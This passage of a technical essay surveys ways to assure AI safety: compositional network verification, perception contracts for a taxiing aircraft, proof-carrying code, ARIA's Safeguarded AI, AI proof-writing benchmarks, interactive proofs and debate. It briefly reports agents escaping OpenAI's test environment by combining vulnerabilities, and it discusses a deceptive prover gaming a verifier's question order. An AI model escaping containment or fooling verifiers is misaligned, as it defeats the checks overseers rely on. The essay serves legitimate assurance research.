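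The difficulty is finding the conditions. Each must be weak enough to be true of the part before it and strong enough to be useful in the proof about the part after it. The two-ReLU network that computes the distance between its inputs illustrates the problem. Suppose we cut it between the ReLUs and the final sum, and call the two ReLU outputs *a* and *b*. If the inputs are between 0 and 1, then so are *a* and *b*, but these ranges only guarantee that the output *y* is at most 2. We can't narrow the ranges, because each ReLU reaches 1 for some input. To prove that *y* is at most 1, we need the condition *a* + *b* ≤ 1, and proving that about the first part takes the same two cases as proving the claim about the whole network, so the cut saves no work.

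When the claim holds, a true and sufficient condition *J* always exists, because *J* can be a complete description of what the first part does. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) automates this kind of reasoning for probabilistic systems. It relies on that fact and describes the challenge as finding a small condition. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), an early proposal to apply the rule to systems with neural networks, also describes choosing the conditions as the main difficulty.

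Probably no method can find small conditions for every safe network. A list of cuts and short conditions, with parts that a program can check quickly, would be a short certificate of safety. If NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have no such certificate, and therefore no such list.

### Cutting a trained network into parts

For some trained networks, a program can find usable conditions by guessing. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) presents CoVeNN, which cuts a network between layers and looks for a range of values for each unit at the cut. It starts with one range that is certainly wide enough and another, based on sampled values, that is probably too narrow. It then uses a verifier to try to prove a range between the two. If the proof fails, the verifier has usually already proved a slightly looser range, and CoVeNN uses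 that one.

In the paper's worked example, the wide range for one unit is −5 to 5, and the sampled values lie between −2 and 2. CoVeNN's guess is −3 to 3. The verifier can only prove −4 to 4, but that is narrow enough for the next part.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 local claims, 20 for each of seven image networks, with an hour per claim and 24 GB of graphics memory. CoVeNN proved 95 of them. On their own, the verifiers NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN proved 14 and 11. Neither proved any claims on five of the seven networks, where they ran out of memory or time. The comparison may favor CoVeNN slightly, because the team did not tune α,β-CROWN the way its developers do.

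The gain seems to come mostly from fitting each part into memory. On the one network small enough to leave whole, CoVeNN proved 11 claims, the same number as NeuralSAT. The deepest network had 110 layers and 706,000 parameters, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 claims after splitting it into three parts. Every tool in the study failed to settle the same 42 of the 140 claims. All the claims tested were local, and Kimi K2 has about 1.4 million times as many parameters as the deepest network.

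A condition at a join can also serve many local claims at once. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes verifiers that store boxes of middle-layer values from which the rest of the network provably gives the required output. If a new query's values at that layer fall inside a stored box, the verifier can stop there. How much computation this avoids depends on how often this happens. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the language for verification queries, allows constraints on a network's hidden values, so users can now write such conditions in a common format.

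### Aircraft that steer by camera

Claims about components are more useful for systems in which a network is only one part. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system, uses a camera image of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that the aircraft never strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

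The analysis first confirmed that the aircraft's controller is safe if the perception system's estimates are always right. It then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. A program worked backwards from the unsafe states and removed every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. The aircraft is safe with any perception system that produces only these sequences, and can end up in an unsafe state with any other.

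This assumption is much weaker than assuming that the estimates are accurate. The coarsest grid has nine possible estimates, three positions times three headings. When the aircraft is well to the right of the line and heading further right, an estimate is acceptable if it makes the controller turn left. Three of the nine do, although two of those are wrong.

But nobody proved that TaxiNet meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible, because the network is complex and because the camera and the changing light are hard to model mathematically. They propose a monitor that compares the estimates with the assumption while the aircraft is moving. The true position is usually unknown at that point, so the monitor has to use a stricter assumption that refers only to estimates. With 101 positions instead of three, this stricter assumption has only 301 states, compared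 with 92,709 in the model of the controller and the aircraft. When they modelled the network's errors on 11,108 images, the probability that the monitor would eventually raise an alarm approached 1 as the run got longer, for both versions of the network they tried. The guarantee is useful only if the aircraft can do something safe after an alarm, such as stop.

Other groups have used data in place of a monitor. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces TaxiNet with a probabilistic summary of its behaviour. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea by using a separate summary for each lighting condition. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers a landing aircraft and a drone. It defines a "perception contract", a condition on the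 network's estimates that, if met, guarantees the safety of the whole system, and then tests the network against it.

| System | Assumed about the network | Proved about the system | Evidence for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | its estimates follow one of the safe sequences | it stays within 8 m and 35 degrees | a monitor during operation |
| Taxiing aircraft and model race car (Watson and colleagues) | it errs as often as it did on sample data for each condition | a limit on the probability of failure | error counts from the sample data |
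| Landing aircraft and drone (Li, Yang and colleagues) | its estimates meet the contract in stated conditions | safe touchdown, safe flight through gates | tests |

The last column is the weak point in every row. TaxiNet got the heading right on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so an assumption based on bright images would be badly wrong at dusk. Watson and colleagues can bound the probability of failure for any order of bright and dark stretches, but their result doesn't cover types of lighting that nobody sampled. Li, Yang and colleagues found that a low sun can make a vision-based system unsafe. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) lists contracts for imperfect components among the tools engineers still lack.

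If the network is small enough, a verifier can prove the assumption. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) builds on Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the condition on the network once. Vehicle translates this condition into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for a theorem prover, where the engineer completes the proof about the physical system. This closes the gap in the last column for networks that Marabou can verify, which do not include large vision networks or language models.

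Premise 1 is false for systems like these. The safety case includes a universal claim, but that claim is about the controller and the aircraft's motion, and the network has to meet only a weaker condition. The evidence that it does is incomplete, though a monitor or a data set can narrow the gap.

### Joins inside a language model

The taxiing system divides cleanly into components because engineers designed the interface between them. Only two numbers pass through it, both have a physical meaning, and the laws of motion determine what happens on the other side.

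We can also cut a transformer between any two layers, but far more numbers cross the cut. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers for every token, and all later layers read from that list. In large models the list has thousands of entries, so for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a condition at one cut has to constrain millions of numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. A range for each number is easy to write down, but it loses the relations between the numbers, as it did when we cut the two-ReLU network.

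Another approach is to replace a part with something easier to analyse. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) compute reliable limits on which inputs lead to a given set of outputs, for networks whose nonlinear steps are polynomials of a special kind. They trained one such network to imitate a transformer block and obtained guarantees for the imitation. They tested experimentally how far those guarantees carry over to the original classifier, a small language model called TinyBERT. A proof about the original would also need a proven limit on how much the two can differ over all allowed inputs, and proving that limit is another verification query about the transformer.

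The narrowest connection within a language model is the text, since each step of generation passes only one new token to the next. We could look for a condition *C* such that whenever the text so far meets *C*, it still does after the model adds a token. If *C* also rules out harmful text, the model would be safe for any length of output. This approach avoids reasoning about repeated steps, but we would still have to prove the single-step claim for the whole model and every text that meets *C*, which is the hard part.

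A useful boundary between components would also have to be stable. Further training can change what a model's activations represent, so a condition that held at the boundary in one version may fail in the next. Interpretability research might still find suitable boundaries. If every dangerous request produced the same small set of signals, and those signals determined how every later layer responded, a developer could prove one claim about the layers before the signals and another about the layers after them. Whether trained transformers have such boundaries is an open question.

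### Safe parts in an unsafe system

The assume-guarantee rule is sound, but it establishes only what follows from its chain of conditions. Proofs that each part is safe usually don't form such a chain, so they don't show that the whole system is safe. Suppose two AI assistants both know a password, and each has been proved never to print the whole password. If one prints the first half and the other prints the second, the password leaks even though both proofs are correct. A user can similarly assemble a dangerous procedure by asking for harmless-looking steps in separate conversations. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 also succeeded by combining vulnerabilities.

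To exclude such cases, the claims about each component have to refer to what the other components reveal or do. For the password, proving that the second assistant prints nothing from the second half would be enough. But someone has to foresee the combination first, and an assistant that writes free text can combine with other systems in more ways than anyone can list.

Claims about components can also be circular. If two programs each repeat the other's last message, then each sends only safe messages as long as the other does. These two claims do not establish that the pair is safe, because if one program starts with an unsafe message, the two will pass it back and forth forever. The argument becomes valid once we add that both first messages are safe and that each later message depends only on earlier ones. Likewise, if AI agents monitor one another and each is trustworthy only as long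 as the others are, the case for trusting at least one of them has to rest on something outside the group.

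## Proving the output instead of the model

Under Premise 1, the proof has to be about the model. If the model's job is to write a program, a developer can ask for a proof about the program instead. Whether the program can be relied on then depends on a small proof checker outside the model, no matter how many AI agents helped write the program.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996 so that an operating system could safely run programs from strangers. It works as follows:

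1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy, for example that the program never reads memory outside its own data.
2. The producer writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. A tool that belongs to the consumer works out from the program's text which statements must be true for the policy to hold. These statements are the proof obligations.
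4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line. If the proof establishes every obligation, the consumer runs the program. Otherwise the consumer refuses it.

The producer can be a careless programmer, a criminal or an AI system with a hidden aim. The consumer has to trust the policy, the tool, the checker and the computer they run on, but doesn't have to assume anything about the producer. If the producer is a frontier model, the proof obligations don't involve its trillion parameters.

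Suppose a model writes a routine that adds up the *n* numbers in a list *a*, stored at positions 0 to *n* − 1. The routine starts with *i* = 0. As long as *i* < *n*, it reads *a*[*i*], adds it to the total and increases *i* by 1. The policy requires every read to use a position from 0 to *n* − 1, because a read past the end could expose other data in memory.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. Here the producer can use 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*. A faulty variant differs in one symbol and loops while *i* ≤ *n*, so the producer has to try a wider invariant, 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* + 1.

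| Proof obligation | Loop runs while *i* < *n* | Loop runs while *i* ≤ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| the invariant is true at the start, when *i* = 0 | true | true |
| every read uses a position from 0 to *n* − 1 | true | false when *i* = *n* |
| each pass leaves the invariant true | true | true |

The checker rejects the variant. No other invariant would help, because the loop reaches *i* = *n*, where the list has no entry. The proof of the correct version is three short lines long and covers lists of any length and contents.

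### Why the hardness theorems do not apply

The checker also refuses some safe programs. Suppose a program finds a position *p* by a long calculation and then reads *a*[*p*]. Perhaps *p* is always within the list, but the only known way to prove it is to settle Goldbach's conjecture. The producer can avoid this by adding a test, so that the program reads *a*[*p*] if *p* is between 0 and *n* − 1 and otherwise stops with an error. The obligation is then trivial to prove without understanding the calculation.

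Rice's theorem rules out a program that gives the right verdict on every program, but this checker only has to recognise a correct proof. If NP and coNP differ, some safe programs have no short proof, but the producer can look for another program that does the job and has one. Network verification doesn't allow this, because the verifier is given one fixed network. If the producer's search fails, the consumer gets no program, which is inconvenient but not unsafe.

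Proving the output has limits. If the output is itself a neural network, such as a successor that the model has trained, verifying it runs into all the earlier difficulties. The proof also covers only the properties named in the policy, so a flight controller can comply with a rule about memory and still stop with an error in mid-air. Finally, the guarantee covers only output that goes through the checker. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 had other ways to act, so requiring proofs for their finished code would not have contained them.

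### World model, specification and verifier

Memory safety depends only on the program and the machine that runs it, whereas harm usually depends on the surroundings too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose an architecture with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
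- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI system that translates old C code into Rust. The world model covers what inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of listed types of vulnerability. For a self-driving car, the world model has to include other road users and the weather, and the car needs monitors that detect when the model's assumptions about them fail.

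The guarantee can cover the AI system or only its output. If it covers only the output, nobody has to be able to interpret the system. Nobody has to understand the proof either, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Whether anyone can build good enough world models is a separate dispute.

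### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check what it does.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI systems for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought he would probably have chosen no team. ARIA shifted its effort to a broader set of open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

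ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the physical applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, but rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

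Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million meant for training AI systems went to the tools instead. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The thesis cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as a precedent. In HACMS, formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter.

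ARIA has kept proof-carrying code but given up on the gatekeeper as a near-term restriction on powerful AI. This is a loss for assurance because a verified firewall can protect its owner from attacks by an unverified AI system, but it doesn't restrict what that system does elsewhere.

### How often AI systems deliver a proof

The new plan depends on AI systems that can write proofs about software. Most tests of this ability use Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove automatically that a program meets its specification, or Verus, which does the same for Rust. The programmer, or the AI system, has to supply the invariants and other intermediate facts.

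*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests nine models on thousands of specifications, asking for a program and a proof. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on 1,006 programming contest problems. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that returns the verifier's error messages to the model so it can try again, and tests the system on 250 contest problems.

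| Test | What the AI system gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny | specification, usually five attempts | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Verus | the same | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | the same | 27% |
| Xie and colleagues, Verus | specification and correct code, one attempt | 14% |
| Xie and colleagues, Verus | only a description in English, one attempt | 7% |
| Breen and colleagues, Dafny | description and specification, one attempt | 12% |
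| Breen and colleagues, Dafny | the same, up to 20 attempts | 56% |

Bursuc and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the nine models solved it, and many of their problems are easier than contest problems. The two VeriContest rates are for the best model, GPT-5.5.

The proof is usually harder to produce than the code. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the VeriContest problems from a description in English, but when given correct code and a correct specification, it could supply the proof for only 13.8%. Repairing a proof using error messages worked much better than making independent attempts. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 20.5% with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that changing the verification method raised the success rate of a system for Lean from 15% to 55% at small computing budgets. The system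 also verified the sorting algorithm Heapsort.

Success rates are rising quickly. On DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs with their proof hints removed, the best result in June 2024 was 68%. Bursuc and colleagues reached 89% with a single model in 2025, and Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% in 2026. But nearly all these programs are short. Most of the tasks that Bursuc and colleagues collected take under 100 lines of code, while a firewall or a kernel takes thousands.

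### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

A valid proof of too weak a claim is more dangerous than a failed proof, because the consumer runs the program instead of rejecting it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating code through Dafny and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard set of coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, so the verifier had mostly confirmed basic properties, such as that the program stops.

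A specification can also be too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a routine should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their own system, every program had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

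Experts make such mistakes too. Xie and colleagues tested the specifications in their benchmark with deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that were incomplete. One specification, for a routine that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted the answer "−9 and −8".

In Breen and colleagues' work, the specifications instead omitted limits on time and memory. Of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the contest's own tests. The others ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer.

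The consumer, not the producer, should therefore write the policy. Breen and colleagues reject any file that drops one of the original requirements or assumes a fact without proof. If the same AI system writes the specification, the consumer has to trust the producer again, at least until a person has read it carefully. Ammann points out that as verification scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to understand and audit them carefully.

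### What refusal costs

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if everything it claims is true, though it may reply "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is safe. By their definition, an AGI can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. A safe and trusted system must therefore fail to solve some problems that people can provably solve.

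In the simplest case, a system *A* always gives an answer about whether a program stops. We write a program *G* that runs *A* on *G* itself. If *A* answers that *G* stops, *G* runs forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* returns 0 and stops. A safe *A* cannot answer that *G* stops, because *G* would then run forever and the answer would be false. So *G* stops, and anyone who accepts that *A* is safe can prove this by the same reasoning, but *A* has to answer "don't know". If we add the fact that *G* stops to *A*, we get a new system, for which we can write a new *G*.

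Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that only estimate the probability that a program stops, to within 0.25. They acknowledge that their examples are worst cases. This example poses almost no difficulty for a checker of program outputs, because *G* only ever returns 0, and a producer can send a one-line program that does the same and has a trivial proof.

The practical drawback is larger. Even with 20 attempts per problem, Breen and colleagues' system produced no verified program for 44% of the contest problems. An organisation that needs those programs will be tempted to run unproven ones.

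### Outputs with no checkable specification

Much of a language model's output is text for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost any fact about the reader's life, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. One alternative is to require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. But a verifier would then have to extract beliefs from the network, which means verifying the model and not just its output.

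Persuasion is at least as difficult. A message can mislead its reader even if every statement in it is true, so checking each statement would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a medical assistant as an example, with a model of the human body as its world model and accurate diagnosis as part of its specification. These goals are in plain English, and no checker can use them until somebody states them formally.

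Premise 1 is therefore false when the output is a program with a precise specification, because the consumer can rely on the program without any proof about the model that wrote it. A hospital could demand a proof for software that calculates a dose, but it would still have to rely on the model for a conversation about whether to take the drug.

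## Interactive proofs and debate

The conjectured limit on the length of safety proofs applies only to written proofs. A checker that can ask random questions can confirm many more claims, which matters for premise 4 (the proofs are too long) and premise 5 (nothing weaker than a proof counts).

### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, an efficient verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The protocol needs two properties:

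- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover, meaning one that follows the protocol, convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, every prover fails to convince the verifier, except with a small probability.

For example, a prover might claim that two graphs differ in more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs differ as claimed, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right in all of 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Nobody knows of a type of short written certificate that works for every such pair of graphs.

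IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. Since PSPACE contains coNP, a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that no allowed input is unsafe, even for a network whose safety has no short written proof. A prover can also convince the verifier that an agent with a fixed memory never reaches an unsafe state.

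### The sum-check protocol on four inputs

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is the sum-check protocol, which a prover can use to prove how many inputs have a given property. Suppose a system's input is two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *f* = *x*₁·*x*₂ equals 1 for unsafe inputs and 0 for safe ones. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, so the true count of unsafe inputs is 1, but a dishonest prover claims that it is 0.

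The verifier could try all four inputs here, but it could not try all 2^300 inputs to a formula with 300 variables, so the protocol does not require it to. Both sides calculate in a finite field *F*, here the whole numbers from 0 to 100, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 101. This gives the formula for *f* values at points such as (5, 7), which are not among the four original inputs.

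The verifier first asks for the sum over *x*₂, with *x*₁ left as an unknown *X*. The honest answer is *f*(*X*, 0) + *f*(*X*, 1) = *X*. The verifier checks that the values of the prover's answer at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed count, then replaces *X* with a random number from the field. In the second round, the verifier does the same for *x*₂. The random numbers in this example are 5 and 7.

| Step | Truth | Dishonest prover | Verifier's check |
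|---|---|---|---|
| claimed count | 1 | 0 | none yet |
| first polynomial | *X* | 2*X* − 1 | values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, so it passes |
| its value at 5 | 5 | 9 | none yet |
| second polynomial | 5*X* | 9*X* | values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so it passes |
| its value at 7 | 35 | 63 | the verifier computes 5 × 7 = 35, so it fails |

The true polynomial *X* would fail the first check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the dishonest prover must send a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so the random number lands on the crossing point with probability at most 1/|*F*|, where |*F*| is the size of the field. Otherwise, the prover must defend another false value in the second round, where it again escapes detection with probability at most 1/|*F*|. Its total chance of escaping detection is at most 2/|*F*|, or just under 2% for a field of 101 elements.

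Larger problems need a larger field. We can turn a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "*a* and *b*" with *ab*, "not *a*" with 1 − *a*, and "*a* or *b*" with *a* + *b* − *ab*. If a network uses fixed-width arithmetic, we can write a verification query about it as a logical formula by adding a variable for each intermediate bit. Each bad input then corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment.

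For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, the protocol takes 300 rounds. The field needs more than 2³⁰⁰ elements, because in a smaller field a nonzero count of satisfying assignments could leave a remainder of 0. The prover sends about 300,000 numbers of 91 digits, or about 11 megabytes, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 10⁻⁸⁴.

Under Kang and Kim's definition, where assurance has no degrees, even this would fall short of a proof. That definition is hard to defend, since the computer that checks a written proof is far more likely to malfunction. Premise 5 is therefore too strict if it excludes interactive proofs. A practical drawback of interactive proofs is that a recording of the conversation convinces nobody else, because a prover who knew the random numbers in advance could have faked it. Each regulator or customer therefore has to ask its own questions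 or trust somebody who did.

### What the prover has to compute

In the example with 300 variables, the honest prover's first answer is a sum over 2²⁹⁹ assignments, or about 10⁹⁰. No known honest prover takes less than exponential time on every instance of a coNP-hard problem. If a polynomial-time prover existed, a developer could verify a claim by running the prover and the verifier on one computer and seeing whether the verifier accepts. That would be an efficient randomised algorithm for a coNP-hard problem, and few researchers expect one to exist.

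Interaction therefore reduces the work of checking a claim without reducing the work of proving it. Written proofs are similar. *On the works of Avi Wigderson (2023)* describes how to rewrite any proof, making it polynomially longer, so that a verifier only has to read a few randomly chosen bits, but somebody still has to find and write the proof.

Premise 4 therefore gives the wrong reason. A verifier who can question the prover can sometimes check a proof that is too long to read. The obstacle is the amount of computing the prover needs, so for a frontier model the argument again depends on the forecast in premise 3.

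In a doubly-efficient protocol, the honest prover takes polynomial time and the verifier much less. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed the best-known one. Its verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the depth of the computation, which is the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, but hardly depends on the total number of steps. The prover's extra work can be small. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra (2014)* puts it at a constant or logarithmic factor for two protocols of this type.

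These protocols only cover computations that somebody can already carry out. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference (2026)* applies sum-check to transformer inference, so a customer can confirm that an output came from the agreed model. A developer could likewise prove that a model passed a million automated tests, but neither proof would cover a prompt that nobody ran.

### Interactive certification in a model checker

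The plain sum-check prover adds up every case, even when a clever solver would need to check only a few. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) avoids this waste in a model checker, a program that decides whether a finite system such as a digital circuit behaves as specified over time. The paper's program, also called iSMC, first solves the problem in the usual way, using binary decision diagrams (compact graphs that represent logical functions), and records each operation on them. The verifier then asks about the record at random points of a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, without repeating the operations.

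The prover can answer using graphs the solver has already built, so its work is proportional to the solver's. Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on circuits from a 2025 hardware verification competition and kept the 53 problems it finished within 15 minutes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Solving time compared with NuSMV, an established tool without certification | 5.84 times as long on average |
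| Solving and proving compared with solving alone | 2.00 times as long on average |
| Verifier's speed compared with the prover's | 33.4 times as fast on average |
| Verifier's longest run | 3.6 seconds |
| Highest probability of accepting a false result | 2.54 × 10⁻⁷ |

These figures leave out the hardest problems, which iSMC did not finish. The verifier also saved little time on some problems, where the record was long and the graphs small. Certification itself took little computation, though. Most of the slowdown relative to NuSMV came from the solver, because iSMC cannot yet certify one operation that makes such solvers much faster.

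The version of iSMC that uses the least memory reverses the order of the questions, which lets the program delete graphs it no longer needs. The reverse order is sound only if the prover forgets each question before answering the next. In the four-input example, a prover that knew the first random number would be 5 could send 46*X* − 23. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, and its value at 5 is 207, which leaves the correct remainder of 5. The prover could then answer the second round truthfully and pass. Czerner and colleagues consider the reverse order reasonable for provers that may be faulty but are not malicious. An AI system that might be deceptive would need the original order, or a guarantee that it keeps no memory between questions.

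iSMC shows that interactive proofs can work in practice when a solver can already find the answer. For a frontier model, no solver comes close to finishing a query about all prompts, so there is no record to certify.

### Models that prove single answers

An AI model can also act as the prover for its own answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound.

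Soundness is guaranteed for every input and every model, so even a malicious model with unlimited computing power can rarely get a wrong answer accepted. Success is guaranteed only on average, meaning the model has to give a provably correct answer on a large share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution but may fail on any particular input.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. A verifier can check that 6 divides both numbers, then ask for integers a and b such that 84a + 30b = 6. The model can reply with −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

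Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute such divisors and prove its answers. One method trains the model on transcripts of conversations that the verifier accepted, and another rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a summary of the paper, reports that the model proved its answer on 96% of inputs after training on annotated transcripts. On the other 4%, the user gets no proven answer but is not misled into accepting a wrong one.

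As with proof-carrying code, the user doesn't need a universal claim about the model, so premise 1 fails for these tasks. But the verifier must be able to recognise a correct answer, and only a person can judge the answers to many safety questions.

### Why human judgment breaks the protocols

The sum-check verifier had to evaluate *f* at (5, 7), which it could do because it had a formula for *f*. Suppose instead that *f* stands for a lawyer's opinion on whether a contract clause is fair. The lawyer can judge real clauses, but there is no formula to extend the opinion to points that don't correspond to any clause.

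Complexity theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false in general once computations may consult an oracle.

Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI models defend opposite answers, and a weaker verifier decides which is right. Suppose the first model has reviewed a contract in about a million steps, some of which depend on human judgment. It states what its working notes contained halfway through, and the second model says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left. The verifier checks that step, asking a person if necessary. This method doesn't need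 algebra because the second model has a reason to point out the error.

In the original proposal, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols that avoid this. For a computation that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, each debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T* and the verifier's as *S* log *T*, and the number of human judgments does not depend on *T*. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. A further version covers human judges who answer inconsistently. However, the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that a careful person could in principle check.

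Debate is less helpful for universal safety claims. Suppose one model claims that no prompt makes a chatbot reveal a secret. Its opponent can refute the claim by showing one such prompt. If the opponent finds none, the verifier accepts the claim. An opponent with unlimited computing power would find such a prompt if one existed, but a real opponent might miss it.

Doubly-efficient debate does not solve this problem. If both honest debaters were fast, a developer could decide the claim in polynomial time, apart from the human judgments, by having them debate each other and seeing who wins. A debate about a universal claim is therefore more like a very good adversarial test than a proof.

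### One prover and a few human checks

Debate assumes that the two models have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that these assumptions are realistic. A dishonest debater may also be able to build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore ask when a single prover is enough.

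Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient interactive proof with a single prover works for all computations that consult an oracle. For example, a computation might consult a million human judgments and output whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. A single false answer would reverse the result, so the verifier would have to check every answer.

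Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. The first is a computation whose result stays the same if at most a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, say 1%. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover lists all the questions and answers and sends a short code computed from the list, a cryptographic commitment that prevents later changes.
2. The prover shows, through a standard cryptographic protocol, that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers.
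3. The verifier picks 200 entries at random and puts those questions to the human judge.

If more than 1% of the answers are false, all 200 checks pass with probability about 13%. With 2,000 checks, that falls to about two in a billion. The number of checks needed is the same for a thousand judgments as for a billion. This protocol assumes that the prover cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions without that assumption, in which the verifier does more work.

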